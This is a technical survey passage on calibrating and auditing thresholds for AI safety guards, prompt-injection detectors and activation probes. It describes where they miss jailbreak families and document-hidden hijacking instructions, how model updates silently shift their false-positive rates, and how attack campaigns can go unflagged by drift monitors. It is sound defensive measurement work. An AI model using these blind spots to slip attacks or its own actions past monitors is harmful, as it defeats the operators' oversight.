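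In a sample of 500 harmless prompts, false-positive rates of 5.4% and 7.6% correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. The detector therefore goes from missing nearly all of this family to missing none of it with only 11 more false alarms. A slightly different sample of ToxicChat could have moved the threshold across part of that gap, so the 11.4% figure is not a stable property of MTK. An operator who finds such a steep rise should report detection rates at several thresholds around the chosen one.

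The original SAA data contained a single request, but MTK's detection rate was also low when the requests varied. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different requests, and MTK detected 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. It detected more than 90% of the same requests without the added string.

Replacing 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA raised detection of SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, with the threshold reset to the same 5% limit. Average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Anyone who repairs a detector for one kind of attack therefore has to retest it on the others.

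At a 1% false-positive limit, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although their average AUROCs went as high as 0.962. The perplexity baseline had average AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.60, yet on three of the four models it caught every SAA prompt at that limit. Using it alongside an internal detector could catch SAA prompts that the detector misses, provided the operator counts the false alarms of both against one limit.

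These attacks were all published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Some families were small, with as few as 19 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues weighted each family equally in the averages.

### One threshold on five kinds of data

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a similar test on three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI's version 2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a standard benchmark, then left it alone. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless items flagged:

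| Test data | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, large | Prompt Guard 2, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 54.8%, 1.0% | 53.2%, 1.0% | 83.7%, 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6%, 1.3% | 1.0%, 16.6% | 8.3%, 19.6% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65.0%, 39.7% | 21.7%, 14.5% | 90.0%, 2.7% |
| Hijacking instructions hidden in documents | 69.3%, 39.7% | 69.3%, 14.5% | 96.7%, 2.7% |
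| Harmless prompts with trigger words | –, 46.0% | –, 19.2% | –, 13.0% |

The share of attacks missed ranges from 1% to 97%, but the change of data doesn't explain all of that. The detectors already missed between 53% and 84% of attacks on the original benchmark, because a 1% limit was too strict for them. On jailbreaks, they missed fewer attacks after the shift than before it. Someone who saw only the row for hijacking instructions would blame the new data for misses that mostly existed before the shift.

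The table also shows why both false alarms and missed attacks need to be measured. On jailbreak data, the large Prompt Guard model missed almost no attacks, but it flagged harmless prompts at more than 16 times the intended rate. The small model raised few false alarms on documents but missed nearly every attack in them.

The detectors' misses in this test mattered in practice, because the attacks they missed succeeded about as often as the attacks they caught. Biswas measured this by giving the attacks hidden in documents to two small language models with no other protection. About two in five succeeded overall.

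### Will resetting the threshold help?

Resetting the threshold could not make ProtectAI's detector effective against the hijacking instructions. Its AUROC on them was 0.424, so documents with a hidden instruction tended to score lower than documents without one. When Biswas set the threshold using the harmless documents themselves, the detector missed 98% to 99% of the hidden attacks. At the original threshold, it had caught about a third of them only because it flagged 39.7% of all harmless inputs.

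A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a different result when Biswas asked it whether each text contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of the hijacking instructions, but its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. An operator could lower it, since the intended false-positive rate was ten times higher. But MTK's results on SAA show that a detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still catch almost nothing at a suitable threshold, so the operator would have to measure detection again at the new threshold.

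### How rare attacks disappear from calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) can't replace these measurements, because it can be low overall even when the error on attacks is high. Biswas found that the large Prompt Guard had an ECE of 0.062 on scams and misinformation hidden in documents, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide missed attacks when a test set contains many harmless items. Suppose a guard gives scores near 0 to m attacks in a test set of N items. ECE weights every item equally, and each item can add a gap of at most 1, so these attacks can add at most m/N to ECE. With 50 such attacks among 1,000 items, the maximum is 0.05. After the evaluator adds 99,000 harmless items with correct low scores, the maximum falls to 0.0005, although the guard still misses the same 50 attacks.

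The published figures fit this argument. Attacks made up 7.2% of the test set, which had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. Multiplying 0.072 by 0.907 gives 0.065, almost exactly the ECE of the whole set. At a prevalence of 0.1%, attacks with the same scores would add less than 0.001 to the ECE.

Biswas is right that a low ECE can coexist with many confident misses, but goes too far in calling the detector badly miscalibrated on attacks. The error on attacks is 1 minus their average score, so it can be large even when a detector is perfectly calibrated. Hu's separate figures for each class have the same problem.

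It is also a poor guide to what the guard catches. The large Prompt Guard's threshold was only 0.004, so it caught 78% of the attacks behind the figure of 0.907 despite low scores. Dilution doesn't affect the detection rate on attacks alone, which measures what the guard catches at its threshold.

### Confidence cutoffs shift too

A confidence cutoff for referring uncertain cases can fail on new data without an obvious change in accuracy. Pham and colleagues used development data to choose a cutoff for each version of their guard that gave the best F1 while the guard still decided at least 80% of cases. They then applied the cutoffs unchanged to three benchmarks of agent records and custom policies.

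The version with calibration training decided 73% to 78% of inputs there, close to the target, while the version without it decided only 34% to 42%. A service that received a million requests a day and had planned for at most 200,000 referrals would have had 580,000 to 660,000 with the second version.

That version's higher F1 on the cases it decided, 87.5% against 75.0% on one benchmark, probably came from keeping easier cases. When both versions had to decide every case, their F1 scores were within about two points of each other on all three benchmarks, so the calibration training had little effect on the quality of the verdicts. It did make the cutoff behave on new data roughly as it had on the old data, which someone planning a review team needs.

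### A test procedure

Both Shire and Kim and Akinrele and Gowda chose thresholds on validation data and held them fixed for every later test. An operator can do the same before deployment, changing one source of data at a time so that the cause of any change is clear:

1. Fix the threshold, the version of the guard, the input template and any rule for combining categories. Measure both error rates on new items from the source used to set the threshold.
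2. Keep the harmful items and replace the harmless ones with items from one new source, such as legal questions, another language or tool outputs. Repeat for each source that the service will meet.
3. Restore the original harmless items and replace the harmful ones with one family of attacks at a time. For attacks hidden in documents, score the same documents with and without the attack.
4. If the policy may change, relabel the original items and recalculate both rates from the stored scores.
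5. Report both rates for every test, with the number of items, then calculate precision and daily flags for a range of plausible prevalences.

The results for a hypothetical guard might look like this:

| Source changed | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 of 200 | 5 of 500 |
| Harmless items: legal questions | 170 of 200 | 40 of 500 |
| Attacks: instructions hidden in documents | 60 of 200 | 5 of 500 |
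| Policy: mild insults now allowed | 150 of 165 | 25 of 535 |

In the second and third tests, one rate has to stay the same because it is computed from the same items. If it changes, something else, such as the template, has changed by mistake.

Five false alarms in 500 items are compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%. Nine false alarms on a new source would therefore be weak evidence of a change, while 40 would be strong evidence. An operator who tests twenty sources should expect about one to look unusual by chance, and should retest any source that looks unusual on new items before acting.

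An overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of request. If legal questions were 5% of harmless traffic and their false-positive rate rose from 1% to 8%, the rate for the whole service would rise only from 1% to 1.35%. Harmless legal questions would then be eight times as likely to be flagged as other harmless requests. Goehausen and Sousa's measure of how well a threshold transfers between datasets can also hide this difference.

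When a source fails the check, the operator can reset the threshold using half of its harmless items, then measure the false positive rate on the other half and the detection rate on the attacks. If detection is still acceptable, a separate threshold for that source will solve the problem. If detection drops sharply, the guard's scores don't separate that source's attacks from its harmless items well enough, and the operator needs to retrain or replace the guard.

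Separate thresholds work only where the service can identify the source of an item before scoring it. The service can distinguish tool text from user text, so those can have different thresholds. But all attack families have to share one threshold, because the service can't identify which family an attack belongs to.

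## Re-checking the threshold when a model is updated

A threshold can also stop working when the inputs stay the same but a model changes. The operator or vendor may replace the guard with a new version that scores the same text differently. Or the guard may be a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the language model it protects. Updating the language model changes those activations, so the probe's scores change even if nobody changes the probe or its threshold.

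A guard that reads text, such as Llama Guard, gives a prompt the same score no matter which model will answer it. An updated model may write different responses, but this changes the guard's inputs, and the tests in the previous section cover such changes.

### When the guard itself is replaced

Updating a classifier can change how many prompts a fixed threshold flags. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Google's Perspective service to rescore about 99,000 prompts that an earlier version had scored by September 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, the earlier version flagged 21,744 prompts and the February 2023 version flagged 11,676. About 10,000 prompts lost their flag and only 232 gained one. Anyone who had kept the threshold at 0.5 now had a much more permissive filter, though not necessarily a worse one,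 since many of the lost flags may have been false alarms.

The changes also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score the toxicity of 37 models at different times over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs with the same version of Perspective, an OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, retrained the model without publishing a changelog or letting users stay on an old version. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. An operator can detect silent updates to a hosted guard the same way.

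Perspective's remaining users have to replace it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. A news site that warns commenters at a Perspective score of 0.8 can't assume that 0.8 means the same thing on another guard. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so an operator can score some of them with the new guard and find the threshold that flags the same share as Perspective does at 0.8. This threshold is only a starting point, because the two guards may flag different texts and the site's own comments may differ from the released ones.

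Calibrated scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI promised scores that would better match probabilities and be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", but it still warns developers that they may have to reset their thresholds. Suppose a calibrated guard gives a score of 0.6 to 100 items, of which 60 are harmful and 40 harmless. A better version, also calibrated, gives the harmful items a 1 and the harmless ones a 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the old version raises 40 false alarms on these items and the new version raises none. The false-positive rate has changed even though a given score means the same probability of harm in both versions.

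In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) proposes keeping the false-positive rate constant instead. For every release, the developers score a large set of harmless items and convert the raw scores to a common scale. On this scale, a threshold of 0.3 always flags about 1% of harmless items, 0.5 flags 0.1% and 0.7 flags 0.01%. Users can then keep their thresholds when the detector changes.

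Berlin tested the conversion on a credit-card fraud detector, fitting it on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on 139,315 others. The threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate transactions flagged 1.02%, and the one meant to flag 0.01% flagged 0.0093%. The raw scores were much harder to interpret, since the raw threshold was 0.0207 for a rate of 0.1% and 0.9993 for 0.01%. The test shows that the conversion can be accurate for one release, but it used only one detector, so it doesn't show how well the conversion works over a series of releases.

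The method needs a lot of harmless data. By Berlin's rule, estimating a false-positive rate p to within a relative margin r takes about 4/(r²p) harmless items. Getting within a quarter of the true rate therefore takes about 6,400 items for a rate of 1% and 64,000 for 0.1%. The common scale also doesn't guarantee good detection. A release that caught almost no harm at a 0.1% false-positive rate would still get a threshold of 0.5 for that rate, so developers have to compare detection rates separately before they ship it.

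### A frozen probe on an updated model

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. It takes very little extra compute because the language model computes the activations anyway. But the developers chose the weights and threshold for one version of the model.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts performs after the model is updated. They tested 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 test cells in total. For each cell, they trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose the layer of the model where the probes ranked prompts best. They set the threshold using a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they swapped in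 the updated model without changing the probe and scored the same test prompts again.

The results are averages over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. The second column gives the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Detection before and after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | |
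| Mistral v0.1, base to chat | ×17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | −0.0058 |
| The same, second dataset | ×9.5 | 71.3%, 89.4% | −0.0039 |
| Gemma 2, base to chat | ×6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | +0.0014 |
| Llama 3, base to chat | ×2.4 | 42.0%, 54.1% | +0.0048 |
| The same, second dataset | ×2.1 | 69.6%, 79.8% | +0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1, base to chat | ×2.2 | 41.1%, 53.5% | +0.0042 |
| Qwen2.5, base to chat | ×1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | +0.0040 |
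| OLMo 2, base to chat | ×3.1 | 38.0%, 57.0% | +0.0043 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, both base | ×3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | −0.0002 |
| **Second phase** | | | |
| Mistral chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | ×0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | −0.0043 |
| Llama chat, 3 to 3.1 | ×2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | −0.0006 |
| Qwen chat, 2 to 2.5 | ×1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | −0.0040 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | ×1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | −0.0010 |
| OLMo 2, first training step after base | ×5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | +0.0030 |
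| OLMo 2, second step | ×1.1 | 82.9%, 83.7% | +0.0004 |
| OLMo 2, third step | ×1.1 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.0000 |
| Tulu 3, second step | ×0.8 | 82.5%, 77.8% | −0.0007 |
| Tulu 3, third step | ×0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | −0.0001 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 cells in the first phase and in 2 of the 9 in the second. In one cell of the second phase, it fell to about a twentieth of its former value. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

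The largest rise, on Mistral, was from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher because Shire and Kim averaged it over the splits.) For a service with a million requests a day, 0.1% of them harmful, the same change would raise daily false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000. The classifier would catch twice as many harmful requests, but precision would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%.

Detection rose in all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled, so the update had effectively lowered the threshold. The second Mistral update had the opposite effect, roughly halving detection while nearly eliminating false alarms. An operator who tracked only complaints about wrongful refusals would have thought the guard had improved.

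The exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern. In four of the ten cells where the rate doubled on average, some splits gave a ratio below 2. The counts also depend on the false-positive limit. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 cells, although it still fell to about a ninth in the same Mistral cell.

### Why the two phases can't be compared

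The two phases differ in more than the kind of update, so the table doesn't establish that turning a base model into a chat model disrupts a probe more than later updates do. In the first phase, both the base and chat models received the bare prompt, without the formatting that chat models expect, and the probe averaged activations over the whole prompt. In the second, chat models received their usual format, and the probe averaged over the user's words only. The phases also used different mixes of data, and Shire and Kim used a rule fixed in advance to choose the updates in the second phase but not the first.

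The way the probe reads the prompt can greatly affect how the false-positive rate changes after an update. When Shire and Kim used only the activations at the last position of the prompt, no false-positive rate in the second phase doubled, and two more fell to half or less. They also chose the layers again for this test, so the position may not explain all of the change. In three second-phase updates, including both that had doubled the rate, the model's input text changed along with its weights.

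A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence that the kind of update matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on either general instructions or safety data, for the same number of steps. The error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers, was five to seven times as large after safety training. It was also largest after the shortest run, which had only 25 steps, so an operator should re-check the threshold even after a small update. They trained each combination only once, and one of the two safety datasets contained some of the test prompts, but the other gave a similar result.

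### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

The mechanism is easiest to see with scores that follow a normal distribution. Suppose harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. After an update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.1. The threshold is now

(2.326 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66

standard deviations above the mean, and about 4.8% of harmless prompts score higher than that. The shift in the mean would have raised the rate to 3.4% by itself, and the wider spread to 1.7%.

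The same shift has a larger relative effect on stricter thresholds:

| Intended false-positive rate | Threshold | Rate after the update | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 14.9% | ×3.0 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 4.8% | ×4.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.93% | ×9.3 |

Suppose the scores of harmful prompts had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, and that the update stretches and shifts them in the same way. Detection at the 1% threshold rises from 75% to 91%, while AUROC stays at 0.983 because the ranking of prompts doesn't change. Most of the first phase follows this pattern.

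Shire and Kim tested how far the mean and standard deviation could explain the real changes. They took the harmless prompts' old scores, stretched and shifted them to match the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many reached the threshold. In the second phase, they did this at seven layers for each update, which gave 63 cases. The calculated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of cases. Shire and Kim had predicted before they saw the scores that the method would succeed.

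That figure overstates how well the calculation works, because in most of the 63 cases the rate hardly changed. The rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 22 cases, and the calculation came within that factor in 17 of them. When it used only the shift in the mean, it did so in 9. A correction that only subtracts the average shift will therefore often be wrong, because it ignores the spread.

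### A check that needs no new labels

The same idea gives a test that an operator can run before releasing an update. The operator needs the harmless prompts that set the threshold T, along with the mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀ of their old scores. Scoring the prompts again through the updated model gives a new mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁. If Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution above z, then:

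estimated change in false-positive rate = Q((T − m₁)/s₁) / Q((T − m₀)/s₀)

The check raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above it is 4.8.

Shire and Kim tried this check on 156 layer cells, which were the nine first-phase cells at every layer they had tested. On an average split, the false-positive rate had doubled or halved in about 103 of them. The check flagged 91.8% of these damaged cells and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. It used different harmless prompts from the ones used to measure the damage.

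A check that raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70 flagged only two of the damaged cells (1.9%). Those limits are reasonable for detecting a loss of ranking, but most of these updates had moved harmful and harmless scores together.

A simpler method, counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold before and after the update, worked about as well. It flagged 93.6% of damaged cells and cleared 88.6% of the others. Counting makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, so it is the better default when enough prompts reach the threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 0.1% limit, only about one does. The estimate from the mean and standard deviation may then be more stable, but it assumes a normal distribution, and that assumption is least reliable so far from the mean.

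General tests for score changes are less useful. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, flagged 96.6% of damaged cells but cleared only 54.3% of the others, because scores can change a lot without affecting how many reach the threshold.

About two thirds of the layer cells were damaged, which is probably a larger share than an operator would see in routine updates. If one update in ten caused damage and the estimate-based check had the same error rates, half of its alarms would be false. That is tolerable because following up on an alarm by measuring the rate on more harmless prompts takes little effort.

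Neither method measures detection; the operator needs labelled harmful prompts for that. An overall count can also miss a change in one kind of harmless request. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the probe's false-positive rate by only 17% on the main test data, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which deliberately contain alarming words. The stored set should therefore include enough difficult harmless prompts for the operator to count false positives on them separately.

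### Studies that judge probes by AUROC

The limits for the AUROC check above come from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which covers two chat models, four kinds of probe and twelve kinds of update. It calls a probe stale if its AUROC breaks either limit. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, caused a drop of 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them degraded least.

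Duan's results show that updates can damage ranking, which barely happened in Shire and Kim's 18 cells. The results differ partly, perhaps, because Duan pooled six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results come from the best layer for each probe. At other layers in their tests, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. The models, data and training also differ, and Shire and Kim say they can't tell which difference matters.

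Duan also measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate, and for three of the four kinds of probe, the median drop was larger in detection than in AUROC. For probes that detect high-stakes conversations, the median drop was 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in detection. These figures still don't show what happens at a frozen threshold, because they assume the threshold has been reset to give a 1% false-positive rate on the updated model.

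*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is more optimistic, concluding from AUROC that developers can reuse probes on a model's successors. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. But the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in another set. The ranking may well be reusable, but an operator would still have to set a new threshold and measure the false-positive rate.

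At the other extreme, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, describe a toxicity classifier that lost its ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones. They trained it on embeddings of online comments, then simulated model updates by adding random noise to the embeddings. AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8.

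The simulation is a poor model of a real update. It adds independent noise that moves each comment in a different direction, which scrambles the order of the scores. A real update applies the same change of weights to every prompt. The noise also seems to be much larger than described. Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as 2% of an embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. But in their formula, 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the embedding's 896 or more numbers. With 896 numbers, the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 60% of the embedding's length, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

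The study reports a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is surprising because adding the same vector should move all the scores by roughly the same amount and leave their order nearly intact. According to its appendix, real updates may behave differently. The study still supports a narrower warning that an operator can't rely on average confidence to reveal a broken classifier.

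### Comparing repairs

The most reliable repair in Shire and Kim's tests was also the simplest. They scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. The table compares this with other repairs that need no new labels, using the nine first-phase cells. A value of 1 means that the false-positive rate is exactly on target:

| Repair | False-positive rate divided by target |
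|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Reset it on new harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Flag the same share of traffic as before, harmful share steady at 1% | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, but the harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Rescale activations, using half harmful and half harmless prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Rescale activations, using traffic that is 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |

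Setting the threshold to flag the same share of traffic as before requires no labels, but it raises the threshold when harmful requests become more common, just as a fixed number of daily reviews does. When harmful requests rose to 5% of traffic, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them.

Rescaling gives each activation the same mean and standard deviation it had when the developers trained the probe. Half of the training prompts were harmful, so the old mean lay midway between the harmless and harmful groups. If the operator computes the rescaling from ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless, it moves harmless prompts to that midpoint, and the probe flags far too many of them. This was worse than not rescaling in eight of the nine cells.

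Duan recommends realignment, which runs the same prompts through both models to find a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones. It repaired all 111 stale cells in Duan's test, which counted a cell as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or returned to above 0.70. Neither criterion involves the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two forms of realignment on 27 cases, their 18 cells and nine fine-tunes of their own. One form left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other did so in 13. An operator who uses realignment to restore ranking should therefore still reset the threshold.

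A reset works only if the stored prompts resemble the deployment's harmless traffic, and they shouldn't be prompts that trained the probe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) resets a probe's threshold after fine-tuning, at the 95th percentile of harmless scores. Its main test reuses prompts from the probe's training data, so the paper adds a second test, on one model, with separate prompts for training, resetting and testing. If the prompts aren't separate, the threshold may be too low, as happened with MTK. The operator also needs to protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can change them can influence the threshold.

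Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. After the Mistral update in the first phase, detection at the reset threshold fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its old value or rose.

An operator should therefore test the reset threshold on labelled harmful prompts before releasing the updated model. If detection has fallen too far, the operator should retrain the probe on the new activations. In 42 of Duan's tests, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probe had lost. The retrained probe has a new score scale, so it also needs a new threshold.

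## Auditing a threshold in service

Once a guard is in use, its operator can easily collect labels for flagged items, because reviewers read them or users appeal. These labels measure precision but not the detection rate, because the harmful items the guard missed are in traffic that nobody read. If reviewers confirm 800 of 2,000 flags, precision is 40% whether the guard missed 100 harmful requests or 10,000.

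An operator who tracks only precision may prefer a worse setting, since raising the threshold usually improves precision while the guard misses more harmful content. User complaints reveal only some of these misses, because someone who asks a chatbot for harmful instructions and gets them is unlikely to report it.

### Sampling above and below the threshold

A random sample of all traffic would measure misses without bias, but when harm is rare, finding enough harmful requests takes a great many labels. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that labelling costs like this could be a disproportionate burden on platforms. They recommend stratified sampling, which uses a classifier to divide the traffic into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. An operator can use the guard's own scores for this:

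1. Divide the whole range of scores into bands, including the lowest scores.
2. Draw a random sample from each band, taking a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Use at most one request per user.
3. Have reviewers label the samples without seeing the scores or verdicts.
4. Multiply the harmful share of each sample by the number of requests in its band.
5. Divide the estimated number of harmful requests at or above the threshold by the estimated total.

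Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a week, has a threshold of 0.80 and can review 3,000 requests:

| Score | Requests | Reviewed | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and above (flagged) | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 800 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 8,000 | 400 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 40,000 | 600 | 3 | 200 |
| Below 0.10 | 950,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated detection rate is 800/1,200, or 67%. Without the weights, the operator would have divided 160 by 173 and got 92%. Based on the same labels, a threshold of 0.50 would catch about 83% of harmful requests but raise the number of flags from 2,000 to 10,000.

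The usual formula for a stratified sample gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 81% for the detection rate. This interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that a band contains no harmful items if its sample has none. Finding none in 1,600 reviews gives only 95% confidence that less than 0.19% of the band is harmful. In a band of 950,000 requests, that allows almost 1,800 more misses, which would lower the detection rate to 27%. Sampling error in the other bands could lower it a little further.

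One harmful request in the bottom sample would have represented 594 in the traffic and cut the estimate from 67% to 45%. To be 95% confident that the bottom band contains fewer than 200 harmful requests, the operator would have to review about 14,200 requests from that band and find none harmful.

The false-positive rate is much more certain. The guard flagged about 1,200 of roughly 998,800 harmless requests, or 0.12%, with an interval from 0.11% to 0.13%. Another 1,800 misses would hardly change the rate.

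Labelling mistakes matter most in the bottom band. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, they will make one or two such mistakes in 1,600 reviews, and each will add 594 nonexistent misses to the estimate. A second reviewer should check every harmful label in this band.

The operator can also divide the bottom band using a signal other than the guard's score. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes on a guard's internal state to estimate whether each verdict was wrong. On one dataset, these probes detected 35% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had passed, while probes that used only the guard's score detected 10%. Shifting review toward requests that such a probe or a second guard flags should uncover more misses for the same effort. But the operator still has to sample the rest of the band, and even if that sample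 contains no misses, the worst-case number of misses is almost the same as before the division.

### What an operator can watch without labels

Audits take time, so operators also track signals that need no new labels:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | a surge in attacks the guard recognises, or in false alarms | harmful requests that pass |
| Score quantiles, such as the 99th percentile | unusual requests that score just below the threshold | attacks that score like ordinary requests |
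| Verdicts on a fixed harmless set | a change in the guard, its template or its software | new kinds of traffic, and any loss of detection |

In the example above, 1,000 new attacks scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 would leave the number of flags at 2,000 but raise the number of requests scoring at least 0.50 from 10,000 to 11,000, so the 99th percentile would rise. Attacks scoring below 0.10 would barely affect either signal.

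A change in the flag rate or the quantiles isn't enough to determine its cause. A launch in a new country could move both without any new harm. Two changes can also cancel out, for example if false alarms rise while the guard catches fewer attacks.

Operators use the fixed harmless set to re-check a threshold after a model update. Because its contents never change, they can use it to tell a change in the guard from a change in the traffic. Adding a fixed harmful set would show whether a new version misses known attacks that the old one caught, but not whether it catches new ones.

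### A monitor tested on simulated attack campaigns

Sandoval and Topcu also use their probes to monitor traffic. An AI judge applies the operator's written policy to label the training examples, but the monitor needs no labels once it is running. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is correct, and another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The monitor tracks how often these estimates fall below 0.5 and below 0.95, and sends an alert if low estimates stay more frequent than normal for long enough. An increase in low estimates suggests missed harm if it occurs among safe verdicts and false alarms if it occurs among unsafe ones.

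They tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with recorded prompts and responses. Each run began with 2,000 items of ordinary test traffic. Over the next 19,000 items, the share drawn from a new category of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, rose steadily from zero to 30%. They did ten runs for each of ten categories, all absent from the probes' initial training data. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic at the time of the alarm, and the medians for single categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%.

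It raised a false alarm on 14 of the 90 streams without a campaign (15.6%, interval 8.8% to 24.7%). Sandoval and Topcu had set the alarm limits to allow false alarms on up to 30%. The 90 streams were variations on a single stream, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

A simpler monitor, which runs the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the guard's recent scores, did almost as well. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms. In this test, the share takes about 1,200 items to rise from 11.5% to 13.4%. Many operators would accept that delay to avoid false alarms, especially as this monitor works without probes or access to the guard's internal state. A third monitor, which tracked low-confidence verdicts, raised an alarm on all 90 clean streams because the share of these verdicts was 6.1% when its limits were set and 7.3% in the clean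 test traffic.

These campaigns were very large for a real service. In a week with a million requests, a campaign with an 11.5% share would send 115,000 of them. The monitor detects only increases above a minimum size, so it might never detect a steady campaign that makes up 0.1% of traffic. If its false-alarm rate held for every 19,000 requests, the same service would get about eight false alarms a week. Stricter limits would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

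Sandoval and Topcu also ran several campaigns in a row, and after each repair they added the latest campaign to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. Two later campaigns, one of fraud and one of material harm, raised no alarm. This system starts labelling only after an alarm, so nobody could have checked whether the campaigns did any damage. Operators should therefore schedule audits even when no monitor raises an alarm.

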